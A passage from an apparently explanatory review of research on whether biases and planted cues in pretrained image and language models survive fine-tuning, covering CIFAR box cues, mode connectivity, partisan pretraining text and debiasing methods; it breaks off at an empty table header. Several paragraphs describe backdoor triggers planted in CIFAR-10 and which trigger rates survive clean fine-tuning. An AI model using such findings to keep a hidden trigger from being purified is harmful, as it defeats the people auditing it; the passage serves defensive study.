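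More fine-tuning data can also create biases that the source network never had. *Variation of Gender Biases in Visual Recognition Models Before and After Finetuning* (Ranjit, Ray and colleagues, 2023) measured how similar six widely used networks' features were for pictures of men, women and objects such as cars and surfboards, both before and after fine-tuning. Networks fine-tuned on larger datasets were more likely to develop new gender associations. Networks pretrained with labels on very large datasets such as ImageNet-21k were more likely than self-supervised networks to keep their old associations. The study did not vary the pretraining data in a controlled way, and it measured features rather than mistakes. Still, its results are a reason to check what a fine-tuning set contains, even when the set is large.

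### Changing the mix of images

Wang and Russakovsky next tested whether they could reduce bias by changing the correlation level of the fine-tuning set. For eye bags, they kept the test set at 20%, meaning that women made up 20% of the people with eye bags, and varied the fine-tuning set from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. Each set had 1,024 images and equal numbers of women and men.

Raising the share of women among people with eye bags from 20% to 30% requires few new pictures. Suppose 400 of the 1,024 people have eye bags. At 20%, these are 80 women and 320 men, and at 30% they are 120 women and 280 men. A researcher would replace 40 women without eye bags with women who have them, and 40 men with eye bags with men who don't. That is 80 pictures, or about 8% of the set.

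Someone who cannot collect more pictures can reweight the existing ones so that some count more in training. In the same example, each of the 80 women with eye bags would count as one and a half. The results below are for MoCo, a network pretrained on unlabelled images.

| Fine-tuning correlation level | AUC, new images | False positive difference, new images | AUC, reweighted | False positive difference, reweighted |
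|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.88 | −0.46 | 0.892 | −0.45 |
| 30% | 0.88 | −0.27 | 0.886 | −0.34 |
| 40% | 0.85 | −0.05 | 0.86 | −0.17 |

At 30%, new images cut the false positive difference by about 40% with no visible loss of AUC. At 40%, they nearly eliminated the difference, but AUC fell by 0.03. Reweighting helped less, perhaps because it repeats the same few women with eye bags instead of adding different ones. With only 128 images, Wang and Russakovsky needed larger changes to the mix.

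The lower AUC at 40% may overstate the loss of useful skill. Eye bags were still correlated with men in the test set, so a network could raise its AUC by using gender. Some of the lost AUC may have come from that shortcut.

The experiment does not show how much inherited bias the new mix removed. Wang and Russakovsky used widely available source networks here instead of the gender-trained one, and at 20% the network learned from the fine-tuning data to associate eye bags with men. The fall from −0.46 to −0.05 therefore combines any correction of pretrained bias with the removal of a bias that the researchers had put into the fine-tuning data. This distinction matters for the claim in the paper's title that fine-tuning data overwrite pretrained bias, though hardly for someone who only wants a less biased classifier.

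The results on COCO were less regular. Wang and Russakovsky fine-tuned networks to recognize chairs, using 5,000 images at a correlation level of 20%. MoCo had an AUC of 0.81 and a false positive difference of −0.015. A network pretrained on pictures of places was more accurate, at 0.84, but more biased, at −0.024. Fine-tuning the places network at 40% instead kept its AUC at 0.84 and reduced the difference to −0.002. These differences are small, and bias did not fall steadily as the level changed. Wang and Russakovsky emphasize that some version of the data always gave high accuracy with less bias, but the best of 11 versions may look good partly by luck, so a practitioner would need separate validation data to choose one.

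Cohen-Wang and colleagues built a very small fine-tuning set by editing photographs of women from CelebA. They copied each photograph and changed only the hair colour, from blond to another colour or the reverse. A CLIP network fine-tuned on 64 of these images was more robust across combinations of gender and hair colour than the same network fine-tuned on all of CelebA. Editing also worked better than balancing the number of photographs in each group.

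A difference between the source networks may explain why this worked when Salman and colleagues' women-only test left the link between gender and age in place. Their source network had learned a strong link between gender and the target label, while CLIP may have had no comparably strong link between gender and blond hair. Fine-tuning on pictures of women alone does little to remove a link the network already has, though it avoids teaching a new one.

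Wang and Russakovsky found a similar pattern for subgroups missing from pretraining. They treated blond and brown hair, for instance, as two kinds of light hair, and pretrained one network on each kind. They then fine-tuned both networks on 128 images, with the positive examples split evenly between the two kinds. On the second kind, the network that hadn't seen it in pretraining had an AUC 0.124 lower than the other network's, averaged over 12 such pairs. With 1,024 images, the gap was 0.036. Raising the second kind's share of the positive examples from 10% to 30% closed the gap in six of the 12 pairs with 128 images and in eight with 1,024. They also fine-tuned networks on 128 photographs, 10% from Dollar Street, a geographically diverse collection, and the rest from COCO, then tested them on household objects from Dollar Street. A network pretrained on ImageNet recognized 8.4% of the objects,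 against 13.1% for one pretrained on more geographically varied pictures. Doubling the share of Dollar Street pictures, which meant about 13 more, raised the ImageNet network's accuracy to 21.7%, though the other network would presumably have improved too.

### The dispute over frozen layers

Wang and Russakovsky suggest that Salman and colleagues reached a different conclusion because they froze layers. Wang and Russakovsky trained every layer in all their experiments, so they did not test this explanation, and Salman and colleagues' results only partly support it. Training every layer helped against the yellow square, but the link between people and dogs survived it. So did the link between gender and age, even on 10,000 balanced faces, more than twice the number at which Wang and Russakovsky's networks converged for eye bags.

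Freezing layers does not guarantee bias transfer either. Wang and Russakovsky point out that Kirichenko and colleagues reduced reliance on spurious features by retraining only the last layer. Ramos and colleagues froze CLIP networks and trained only a small connector between each one and a language model, yet found no consistent link between bias before and after this training. They argue that training each connector to fit the same language model made the networks more alike. The average similarity between the networks' representations rose from 0.940 to 0.994. But they adapted only ten networks, and their strongest correlation, 0.61, fell just short of statistical significance, so they could easily have missed a moderate effect.

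The choice of attributes may also explain some of the disagreement about faces. Wang and Russakovsky kept only attributes that look the same on women and men, which excluded "young", the label Salman and colleagues used. Age probably shares more visual cues with gender than glasses or earrings do. The source networks also differed. Salman and colleagues' network had already learned to use gender for the target task, while Wang and Russakovsky's had mainly learned to detect gender.

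Architecture may also have mattered. Wang and Russakovsky used only a ResNet-50 and cite Salman and colleagues as evidence that results are similar across architectures. But the results are similar only with frozen layers. With full fine-tuning, which Wang and Russakovsky used throughout, ResNet-18 seemed to keep more of the yellow-square bias than the other architectures.

Training settings also differed. Wang and Russakovsky searched for the learning rate and weight decay with the lowest validation loss, while Salman and colleagues list a single setting for their face data, a learning rate of 0.05 and 20 passes through the data. To isolate the effect of freezing, someone would have to fine-tune the same skewed source network on the same balanced faces, with its earlier layers either frozen or trainable, and vary the number of images and training steps separately.

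## Box cues in CIFAR images and the fine-tuning learning rate

The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights. Wang and Russakovsky searched for the best rate and Salman and colleagues used preset rates, so neither study shows how much the rate matters. Lubana and colleagues varied it in an experiment on CIFAR-10, using a small box whose position revealed the label.

They set aside 2,500 of the 50,000 training images and trained a ResNet-18 on the other 47,500. On 60% to 90% of these, they drew a 3×3-pixel box in a position that depended on the class. Whatever the share, when a box appeared, its position always matched the class. The remaining images had no box, so the network could classify them only by looking at the object. There were 19,000 of these images when the share with a box was 60%, and 4,750 when it was 90%.

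The researchers then fine-tuned the whole network on the 2,500 images they had set aside, none of which had a box. They used a small initial learning rate of 0.001 or a medium one of 0.01, compared with 0.1 when training a network from scratch.

### Four test sets

Because the box is artificial, the researchers could change the box and the picture separately. The table shows what two extreme kinds of network would score on each test set, then the actual scores of a source model trained with boxes on 90% of its images.

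| Test set | Network that ignores the box | Network that uses only the box | Small rate | Medium rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No box | Its normal accuracy | About 10% | 64.7% | 67.2% |
| Correct box | Its normal accuracy | About 100% | 97.9% | 95.4% |
| Box in a random position | Its normal accuracy | About 10% | 15.3% | 49.6% |
| Random picture, box kept | About 10% | About 100% | 90.7% | 46.6% |

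In the last set, the "correct" answer is the class the box indicates, so "aeroplane" is correct for a picture of a cat with its box in the aeroplane position.

After fine-tuning at the small rate, the network correctly classified 64.7% of images without a box, so it could recognize objects. But when a box was present, it gave the box's class 90.7% of the time, whatever the picture showed. A researcher who tested it only on images without a box would have missed this reliance on the box. At the medium rate, the network gave the box's class about half as often and was slightly more accurate on images without a box.

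Lubana's group trained a network from scratch on the same 2,500 images, and it scored 9.7% on the last test set. The box therefore had no such effect on a network that had not learned it in pretraining.

### More boxes, but not always more bias

Lubana and colleagues repeated the experiment on two other datasets. On CIFAR-100, the colour of the box indicated the first digit of the class number and its position the second. In Dominoes, they joined each CIFAR-10 picture to a picture of a piece of clothing, with one type for each class. The next table shows how often the fine-tuned networks predicted the class indicated by the box or the clothing when the main picture was random. Chance is about 10%, or 1% for CIFAR-100.

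| Dataset and learning rate | 60% with cue | 70% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small | 90.1% | 91.1% | 90.9% | 90.7% |
| CIFAR-10, medium | 83.4% | 78.6% | 63.6% | 46.6% |
| CIFAR-100, small | 93.6% | 95.7% | 97.0% | 30.9% |
| CIFAR-100, medium | 85.3% | 89.8% | 90.5% | 57.9% |
| Dominoes, small | 62.4% | 66.5% | 67.7% | 65.6% |
| Dominoes, medium | 56.1% | 58.7% | 61.3% | 57.5% |

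Making the cue more common in pretraining did not consistently help it survive fine-tuning. On CIFAR-10, how common the cue was made almost no difference at the small learning rate, and at the medium rate the most common cue survived least. On CIFAR-100, reliance on the cue rose slightly as the cue's share increased to 80%, then fell sharply at higher shares. These results are averages over three training runs, and the differences on Dominoes are small and may be due to chance.

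Despite the fall to 30.9% on CIFAR-100, the box still affected the network. A box in a random position cut its accuracy from 24.5% to 4.9%. The network often gave an answer that matched neither the box nor the picture, much as the yellow square caused mistakes without pointing to a particular class.

One likely reason for the falls at 90% is that the source model had learned less about the objects. It would then make larger errors on images without boxes, and the resulting larger training steps can disturb units that respond to both boxes and objects. A source model that already recognizes most objects changes little during fine-tuning, so it keeps its response to the box. This explanation would also fit the yellow-square experiment, where the square's frequency had no clear effect after transfer.

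*Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning* (Min, Qin and colleagues, 2023) found a stronger version of the same pattern with backdoor triggers. The researchers planted four kinds of trigger in CIFAR-10 and fine-tuned the networks on clean images. Fine-tuning largely removed the trigger's effect when at least 10% of the training images had the trigger, but mostly failed at lower rates. With a *BadNets* trigger on 1% of the images, the attack still worked 99.8% of the time after full fine-tuning.

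They suggest a different explanation, based on how the network represents the trigger. In a plot of one network's features, images with a common trigger formed a separate cluster, while images with a rare trigger were mixed in with ordinary images of the target class. Fine-tuning can more easily change how the network responds to a separate cluster without losing accuracy on the ordinary images. The plot covers only one of the four attacks, and three of the four relied on false labels. The result is therefore a reason not to assume that rare features are harmless, but it does not directly explain the box experiment.

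### A straight line between two networks

Lubana and colleagues also compared the weights of the networks before and after fine-tuning. If the source model has weights θ₁ and the fine-tuned model θ₂, one can mix them:

θ(t) = (1 − t)θ₁ + tθ₂

This gives the source model at t = 0, the fine-tuned model at t = 1, and a network with the average of their weights at t = 0.5. The two models are linearly mode connected if the loss along the line between them never rises above the weighted average of the losses at its ends. A rise above that average is called a loss barrier.

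Two networks can have a barrier between them just because their units are in a different order. Suppose one network's first unit detects fur and its second detects wings, and its score is the first minus the second. Another network has the same two units in reverse order and subtracts the first from the second, so the two networks always give the same answer. But halfway between them, both units respond equally to fur and wings, and their weights in the score are zero, so the averaged network cannot tell a cat from a bird. Researchers therefore reorder one network's units to match the other's as closely as possible before looking for a barrier.

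Lubana et al. call two networks mechanistically similar if they are unaffected by the same changes to the input. A network that relies on the box and one that ignores it are dissimilar, because moving the box affects only the first. They conjecture that if two networks both fit the data but a loss barrier remains between them even after their neurons are reordered, the networks must be mechanistically dissimilar.

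To test this, they fine-tuned networks for 100 passes on the original CIFAR-10, which has no boxes. With small and medium learning rates, the fine-tuned network usually remained connected to its source model and reacted to the box similarly. With a large rate, a barrier separated the two models, and the fine-tuned network ignored the box. So fine-tuning on a full-sized dataset without the box usually did not remove the bias unless the learning rate was large.

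The conjecture is of limited use for detecting bias. Under the conjecture, a barrier implies different mechanisms, but someone checking a fine-tuned network would want to know the converse, whether the absence of a barrier means that the old bias is still there. Lubana and colleagues acknowledge that dissimilar networks could still be connected.

The proof in their appendix shows that different mechanisms imply a barrier in a simple setting. They present it as verifying their conjecture, but the conjecture is the converse, that a barrier implies different mechanisms. The proof covers a network with one hidden layer and two features, one simple and one complex, that both predict the label perfectly. Two connected networks must have the same units active for every input. If one network relies on the simple feature and the other on the complex one, their units activate differently, so there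 must be a barrier. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how networks work internally, still describes the claim that a barrier implies different mechanisms as a conjecture.

A fine-tuned network could also be connected to its source for a simpler reason. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) notes that linear connections are common between networks that share the early part of their training. A fine-tuned network shares all of its source model's training, and with a low learning rate it may not move far enough to reach a loss barrier. Results on the four test sets are more direct evidence that the bias survived.

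Work on text classifiers gives some independent support for a link between barriers and mechanisms. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) found that models fine-tuned on the same task fell into clusters, with models connected within each cluster and barriers between clusters. In a task that involved judging how two sentences relate, models in one cluster behaved as if word order did not matter, while those in another used rules of thumb about syntax.

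### Why a large learning rate can remove the cue

In the linear model, even a very large learning rate would leave the weight on an absent feature unchanged, so the effect of a large rate must come from something the linear argument leaves out.

One possible explanation is that large steps can disrupt the units that respond to both boxes and objects. The network then has to rebuild those units from images without boxes, which do nothing to restore the response to the box. Lubana and colleagues describe fine-tuning at a large learning rate as essentially equivalent to training from scratch.

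Weight decay may also contribute, because it shrinks weights faster at higher learning rates. Suppose the large rate was 0.1 and the decay strength was 0.0001, as in their training from scratch. Over 100 passes through CIFAR-10, with their schedule of falling rates, a weight that received no other updates would shrink to about 42% of its original size. With an initial rate of 0.001, it would keep about 99%.

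A large learning rate also makes the network lose useful features. On the set of 2,500 images, large rates made networks ignore the box but often left them inaccurate on ordinary images, so Lubana's group omitted these results from their main comparison. A large rate can therefore reduce the benefit of pretraining. Their network trained from scratch on those images was 47.5% accurate, compared with 64.7% to 75.8% for the networks fine-tuned at small and medium rates.

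Min and colleagues found a similar trade-off without changing the learning rate. They replaced the last layer's weights with random ones, froze that layer, and trained all the earlier layers, which forced the features to change. Averaged over their attacks at low trigger rates, the attack success rate fell from 89.9% to 15.1%, while accuracy on clean images fell by about three points.

The bias also disappeared when every source image had a box, even at a small learning rate. The source model could classify all its training images by the box and had learned to ignore the objects. Its features were of little use on images without boxes, so it had to learn the task almost from the beginning during fine-tuning, and this removed the bias.

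A network can learn the real feature even when a cue perfectly predicts the label. Kirichenko and colleagues used their own version of Dominoes, with a handwritten digit as the cue. When the digit always matched the label, the networks misclassified every mismatched image in the worst-performing group. Yet their features contained enough information to distinguish other digits or pieces of clothing, but not cars and trucks from CIFAR-10, which are much harder to recognize than digits. The boxes in Lubana and colleagues' experiment also competed with CIFAR images.

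Later work found that large learning rates can help for another reason, but only when some training examples contradict the cue. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, tested several architectures and datasets. They argue that a large rate makes the network's scores grow quickly, so it becomes very confident in its mistakes on the contradicting examples.

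In an invented case with two classes, 2.5% of examples contradict the cue and the network relies on the cue alone. If its scores are 2 and −2, the contradicting examples account for about 30% of the total logistic loss. If the scores grow to 6 and −6, those examples account for about 98%, so training concentrates almost entirely on them.

Barsbey and colleagues found the same benefit when they fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained transformer on CelebA, where gender and hair colour are correlated but some faces break the pattern. Target data without the boxes contain no such exceptions, so learning from exceptions cannot explain why a large learning rate removed the box bias.

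### Retraining only the last layer

Last-layer retraining takes much less compute than full fine-tuning. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer on a small balanced set, which raised accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background in Waterbirds from 74.9% to 92.9%. Average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2% because the network benefited less from backgrounds that usually matched the bird.

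Retraining the last layer on balanced data works because the network has often learned the real feature but gives it too little weight. The network trained only on birds with matching backgrounds had 38.4% accuracy on the worst group, but it reached 94% when the test birds had plain grey backgrounds, almost as high as a network trained without backgrounds. It had therefore learned the features needed to recognize the birds, and a new last layer trained on balanced data learns to rely on them.

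Lubana and colleagues instead retrained the last layer on images without boxes. They also tested linear probing followed by fine-tuning, which Kumar and colleagues recommend. This two-stage method averaged ten points higher accuracy than ordinary full fine-tuning on ten tests where the data differed from the fine-tuning data. However, it can preserve a planted feature along with the useful ones.

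| CIFAR-10 method | No box (60% cue) | Random picture, box kept (60%) | No box (90%) | Random picture, box kept (90%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, small rate | 75.8% | 90.1% | 64.7% | 90.7% |
| Fine-tuning, medium rate | 75.7% | 83.4% | 67.2% | 46.6% |
| Last-layer retraining | 71.6% | 57.1% | 59.3% | 40.7% |
| Linear probing, then fine-tuning | 70.6% | 70.7% | 59.7% | 37.8% |

Both methods left the networks far above the 10% expected from one that ignores the box, but they reduced reliance on it more than ordinary fine-tuning did. They probably did so because they discarded the old last layer, which had learned to link boxes to classes. Ordinary fine-tuning could keep that layer, since the classes had not changed. Min and colleagues isolated this effect with their rare triggers, whose average success rate after full fine-tuning was 74.4% with the old last layer and 52.6% with a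 new random one.

Whether to freeze or train the earlier layers also depends on where the bias comes from. *A Closer Look at Model Adaptation using Feature Distortion and Simplicity Bias* (2023) used Dominoes to study the case where the pretrained features are good but the adaptation data contains a misleading cue. Full fine-tuning was especially likely to make the network rely on the simple cue, and training only the last layer worked best when the correlation was 99% or 100%. Freezing keeps the features the source model learned, which helps if they are good but hurts if they contain the bias.

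Last-layer retraining may not remove the bias even when it raises accuracy on the worst group. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) examined the method on medical data and found that the resulting networks were still susceptible to spurious correlations.

### Pushing the network away from its source

Lubana and colleagues used their conjecture to design a method they call connectivity-based fine-tuning. It adds two terms to the ordinary loss:

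loss = L(clean images; θ) + |1 − L(box images; θ(t))| + D/K

Here L is the usual classification loss, θ the current weights, and θ(t) a point on the line between θ and the source weights, usually near the middle. K is the number of classes.

The first term teaches the network to classify images without boxes. The second creates a barrier by pushing the loss on images with boxes towards 1 partway along the line. In the third, D measures the distance between the network's average features for each class with and without boxes. Reducing D makes the network treat the two kinds of image alike.

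On CIFAR-10, this nearly eliminated the bias. With boxes on 90% of the source images, the network was 67.9% accurate without a box and 68.1% accurate with a randomly placed one. It followed the box on random pictures only 13.1% of the time. The method was less successful on CIFAR-100, where the network followed the box on random pictures 46.0% of the time, against a chance level of 1%. This contradicts the paper's description of the resulting representations as completely invariant to the cues.

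Removing one term at a time shows what each contributes. Without the barrier term, the CIFAR-10 network followed the box 20.5% of the time, much less than after ordinary fine-tuning, but the CIFAR-100 network did so 82.2% of the time. Without the third term, the barrier led the Dominoes network to avoid the class that the clothing indicated instead of ignoring the clothing. Its accuracy was 66% without the clothing but only 21.2% with the correct clothing.

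The comparison with the other methods is uneven because only connectivity-based fine-tuning uses images with boxes. Someone who downloads a network usually has no access to its pretraining data. Anyone who knows about the box could instead create balanced target data by drawing boxes in random positions. Lubana's group did not include this simpler remedy in their main comparison, so it is unclear how much of the benefit comes from the barrier rather than from the images with the cue.

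Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors*, also relied on knowing the cue. They added a pattern to some CIFAR-10 training images of one class, keeping the labels correct. The trained network was 5.6 points more accurate on images of that class when they had the pattern. Fine-tuning on 10 or 20 images with the pattern removed widened the gap to about 11 points, mainly because accuracy on images without the pattern fell.

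Their own method takes an image with the pattern and a copy without it, finds the layer most responsible for the difference in the network's predictions, and edits that layer so that both versions produce similar features. This reduced the gap to 0.1 points with 20 images and to 1.9 points with a single image.

### An easy cue and an unchanged task

Two features of the box experiment make the cue more likely to survive. The task is the same before and after fine-tuning, as in the experiment with people and dogs, so the network can still directly use a learned link between a position and "cat". Lubana and colleagues also built the cue to be easy to learn, and a subtler one might not survive as well.

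Yang and colleagues also tested a less artificial cue, the coloured patches that appear beside some benign lesions in photographs of skin. Before fine-tuning, the network was 26 points more accurate on photographs with patches than on those without. Fine-tuning on 20 photographs with the patches edited out reduced the gap to 11.5 points, whereas the same number of images had widened the gap for the planted CIFAR-10 pattern. But accuracy fell on both kinds of photograph, from 87.5% to 64.5% with patches and from 61.5% to 53.0% without.

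## Slanted pretraining text and the language models fine-tuned from it

Repeating pretraining with a single change takes far more computation for language models than for small image networks. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, needed about 20,000 processor-hours for each of their language models, which were still well behind the best of the time. Most researchers therefore continue the pretraining of an existing model on text they have chosen instead, edit its weights before fine-tuning, or leave pretraining unchanged and swap the fine-tuning data between models.

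A political slant runs through thousands of articles, whereas a yellow square sits in one place in a picture and a trigger in text is usually a fixed string. Researchers can't insert a slant into a test sentence or delete it as they can a square or a string, so they mostly compare a model's answers across different kinds of test examples.

### Pronouns and partisan news

Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, came close to changing a single feature of the text. They had saved their models at regular intervals during pretraining and recorded the order of the data, so they could repeat the last 7% of pretraining with the same text in the same order, except that feminine pronouns replaced masculine ones. They did this at four model sizes, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and tested how strongly each model linked occupations with the stereotypical pronoun. The link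 weakened at every size, and the largest model went from favouring the stereotype to going against it. But they tested the models straight after pretraining, so the experiment can't show whether the change would survive fine-tuning.

In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) traced political slant through pretraining and fine-tuning. They built six collections of about the same size, each containing left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning text from either news sites or Reddit, and removed posts that a classifier labeled hateful. They then continued pretraining two models on each collection: RoBERTa, which fills in missing words, and GPT-2, which continues a text.

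To measure political leaning, the researchers used the 62 statements of the political compass test, which gives a social score from −10 (liberal) to 10 (conservative) and an economic score from −10 (left) to 10 (right). They compared the probabilities RoBERTa gave to words like "agree" and "disagree" for the blank in "I ___ with this statement". GPT-2 wrote a reply to each statement, and another model classified whether the reply agreed.

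Left-leaning text generally moved the models to the left and right-leaning text moved them to the right. The most striking shift came from left-leaning Reddit posts, which took RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 to −3.03. Most shifts were much smaller. On average, Reddit changed RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 and news changed it by 0.64. News changed the economic score more, by 0.90 compared with 0.61 for Reddit. The 1.60 average is hard to reconcile with the six-point shift, which alone would bring the average for three Reddit collections to 2.0. Shifts in opposite directions may have partly cancelled out.

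Training RoBERTa on more partisan text and for more passes did not push it to the extremes. Feng and colleagues suggest that a leaning from the original pretraining is hard to change, perhaps because that pretraining used so much more text.

### Detecting hate speech and misinformation

Feng and colleagues then fine-tuned the original RoBERTa and four partisan versions to detect hate speech and misinformation, using the same data and settings for all five. The table's overall scores are balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on each of the two classes. The last four columns show performance on hate speech aimed at particular groups.

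| Added text | Misinformation, overall | Hate speech, overall | Black people | LGBTQ+ people | Men | White people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning news | 88.6 | 88.8 | 89.9 | 90.2 | 85.6 | 86.2 |
| Left-leaning Reddit | 87.8 | 88.8 | 89.8 | 90.0 | 86.2 | 85.1 |
| Right-leaning news | 86.5 | 88.5 | 88.8 | 88.9 | 86.9 | 86.4 |
| Right-leaning Reddit | 86.0 | 88.3 | 88.0 | 88.4 | 83.7 | 86.9 |

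The left-leaning versions did one to two points better on hate speech against Black and LGBTQ+ people. Feng and colleagues also report that right-leaning versions tended to do better on hate speech against dominant groups. This was true by a small margin for white people, but for men, the version trained on right-leaning news did best and the one trained on right-leaning Reddit did worst.

When detecting misinformation, the left-leaning versions were stricter with right-leaning outlets and more lenient with left-leaning ones, and the right-leaning versions did the opposite. In one example, both right-leaning versions accepted a false item that quoted Donald Trump on a crime epidemic, while both left-leaning versions rejected it. The verdicts were reversed for a false item that quoted Bernie Sanders on water bills in Flint.

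The best and worst partisan versions differed overall by 2.6 points on misinformation, with about 21,000 training examples, and by 0.4 points on hate speech, with about 77,000. This resembles the image result that pretraining matters more when the fine-tuning set is small. But the comparison is loose because the tasks differ, and a second hate-speech dataset had a larger gap of 0.9 points even though it had more training examples (133,000).

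These differences show that the choice of pretraining text can still affect a classifier after fine-tuning, but not that political slant is the cause. Left-leaning and right-leaning sites also cover different subjects in different words, and a model pretrained on more text about a group may be better at recognizing insults against it, whatever the politics of the text.

### Removing bias before fine-tuning

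Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, tried to remove bias from RoBERTa before fine-tuning, rather than add it, and checked whether the resulting classifiers treated people more equally.

One classifier predicted people's occupations from more than 400,000 online biographies, covering 28 occupations, with the pronouns deleted. The researchers counted a biography as a woman's if it had used "she". They divided the share of women's biographies the classifier got right by the share of men's, so a ratio of 1 meant equal accuracy. The other classifier flagged toxic comments from Wikipedia discussion pages. The researchers measured how often it wrongly flagged harmless comments that mentioned one of 50 identity terms, such as "gay" or "Jewish".

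They used an algorithm to subtract the directions associated with bias from RoBERTa's word representations, or added random noise to those representations. In the most drastic change, they replaced all the pretrained weights with random ones, which amounts to having no pretraining.

None of this did much to reduce the occupation classifier's bias. Subtracting the bias made RoBERTa less likely to link occupations with a gender before fine-tuning, but after fine-tuning, male surgeons were still 1.3 times as likely as female surgeons to be recognized as surgeons. Even a model with no pretraining had nearly the same pattern of gender gaps across occupations (a correlation of 0.93). The paper's plots show that the size of the gaps changed little too. The correlation alone couldn't show this, because it would stay at 1 if every gap halved.

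The toxicity classifier responded slightly more. Adding noise or skipping pretraining modestly reduced the typical bias, but not the largest biases, such as the one against the word "gay". Skipping pretraining also lowered accuracy from 94.3% to 67.4%, which makes that classifier hard to compare with the pretrained one.

Steed and colleagues then used a regression to separate the two possible sources of bias. For occupations, it was

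log(ratio) = β₀ + β₁ × upstream bias + β₂ × share of women + adjustments

where upstream bias is how strongly RoBERTa linked the occupation with "she" before fine-tuning, and the share of women is the proportion of that occupation's biographies in the fine-tuning data that were about women. A 10% increase in the share of women went with a 6.5% increase in the ratio. A large reduction in upstream bias, equal to what the algorithm had achieved for nurses, went with a change of only 0.5%, and in the opposite direction to the one that bias transfer predicts.

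The upstream effect was larger for toxicity. Wrongful flags rose by 3.7% when RoBERTa's associations with a term were one standard deviation more negative, and by 6.3% when the share of the term's mentions that were toxic increased by 10%.

The regression can't establish that the share of women causes the gaps. Steed and colleagues tested this by balancing the numbers of women and men in each occupation, and the gaps barely changed. They point out that balancing the numbers doesn't change the wording of the biographies. A model trained on the fine-tuning data alone, without pretraining, learned much the same gaps, which is stronger evidence for the role of those data.

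### When the fine-tuning data never mention the group

Another test by Steed and colleagues is closer to the experiments with planted features because its fine-tuning data was feature-free. They deleted every comment that mentioned an identity term. A model without pretraining then lost its pattern of bias (the correlation with the original was 0.09), while the pretrained model kept it (0.93). The pretrained model even classified the word "gay" on its own as toxic, although the word did not appear in the fine-tuning data.

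This is the kind of bias transfer the linear argument describes, and it limits the paper's general conclusion. A few mentions of a term like "gay" in the comments were enough to give a model without pretraining the same biases, so the source model hardly mattered. If the comments didn't mention identity terms, the pretrained model relied on what it had learned earlier. Cutting mentions by 10% went with 7.2% fewer wrongful flags from the pretrained model, but it hardly changed which terms were wrongly flagged most often.

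Steed's results and Feng's are compatible. Feng's team found differences of one or two points between groups, which would barely show up in correlations like those Steed's team used. The interventions also differed, because Feng's team changed the pretraining text itself, while Steed's team subtracted a direction from the word representations, which removes one measurable sign of bias but may leave associations from the same text in the deeper layers.

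### Swapping instruction data

Itzhak and colleagues swapped the fine-tuning data of OLMo and T5 and left pretraining unchanged. OLMo normally learns to follow instructions from Tulu-2, a collection of conversations, and T5 from Flan, a collection of over a thousand tasks in question-and-answer form. They cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000 to match the size of Tulu-2, then fine-tuned each model on each collection.

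Each cognitive bias was measured with pairs of prompts. For anchoring, one prompt asked what percentage to allocate to some purpose, and the other asked the same question after first asking whether the model would allocate more than 74%. The difference between the answers gave a score from −1 to 1.

OLMo and T5 were useful because they showed some opposite biases after their usual instruction training. On one measure of belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by how believable its conclusion is, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50. After the swap of instruction data, most OLMo models still scored negative and most T5 models still scored positive. The signs should have reversed if the instruction data were responsible.

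The random seed sets the order of the training examples and the starting values of new weights, and either can change a bias score. Some biases were near zero with one seed and much higher with another. The researchers could have mistaken such a difference for an effect of the data if they had run each combination only once, so they used three seeds and averaged the scores. The averages correlated only moderately with the scores of the original instruction-trained models, at 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5.

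The researchers compared all 32 biases at once by treating each model's scores as a point in space and measuring how tightly the points clustered under different groupings. The silhouette score they used is 1 for compact, well-separated groups and about 0 for overlapping ones. Grouping by pretrained model gave 0.104, grouping by instruction data 0.028, and random grouping 0.014. Pretraining clearly mattered more than instruction data, but at 0.104 the groups still overlapped a great deal, so the score is too weak to support the claim that pretraining is the main source of these biases.

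Itzhak and colleagues fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones frozen, so their method may also have exaggerated the influence of pretraining. They partly addressed this by checking versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that others had fully fine-tuned on either Tulu-2 or ShareGPT, another instruction collection. These versions also grouped by pretrained model, and since both pretrained models have about 7 billion parameters, a difference in size can't explain the grouping.

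Even so, a swap can't identify the text responsible for a bias, because it replaces the whole pretrained model. Tracing a bias to particular documents requires changing only those documents, as Biderman and colleagues did with pronouns.

Steed's group found that fine-tuning data affected bias more than pretraining did, and Itzhak's group found the reverse. The results likely differ because Steed's group fine-tuned on biographies, which contained thousands of direct examples of the decision on which the model was later biased. General instruction data probably contain little about anchoring or belief bias, so fine-tuning on them changes those biases less.

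### Adapters and invented nationalities

Freezing layers preserved more bias in most of the image experiments, but in text summarization it can preserve less. In *When Do Pre-Training Biases Propagate to Downstream Tasks?*, Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2023) took Wikipedia biographies and replaced each person's name with one from another country. In one biography, they renamed a French sprinter "Naoki Tsukahara" and left the rest of the text describing a Frenchman. They used BART, a language model fine-tuned on news articles, to summarize it, and the summary said he was born in Tokyo.

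BART made this kind of mistake in 27.1% of summaries with an Asian name and 2.8% of those with an American one. It made more mistakes for nationalities that it could predict from a name before fine-tuning (a correlation of about 0.8). Memorization of famous people doesn't fully explain this, because names from outside Wikipedia produced a similar pattern.

The researchers then compared ways of fine-tuning BART, including adapters, which are small trainable layers added to a network whose original weights stay frozen. ROUGE-L measures how closely a summary matches one written by a person.

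| Method | Mistakes, all names | Mistakes, European names | Mistakes, Asian names | ROUGE-L | Average length of copied passages (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
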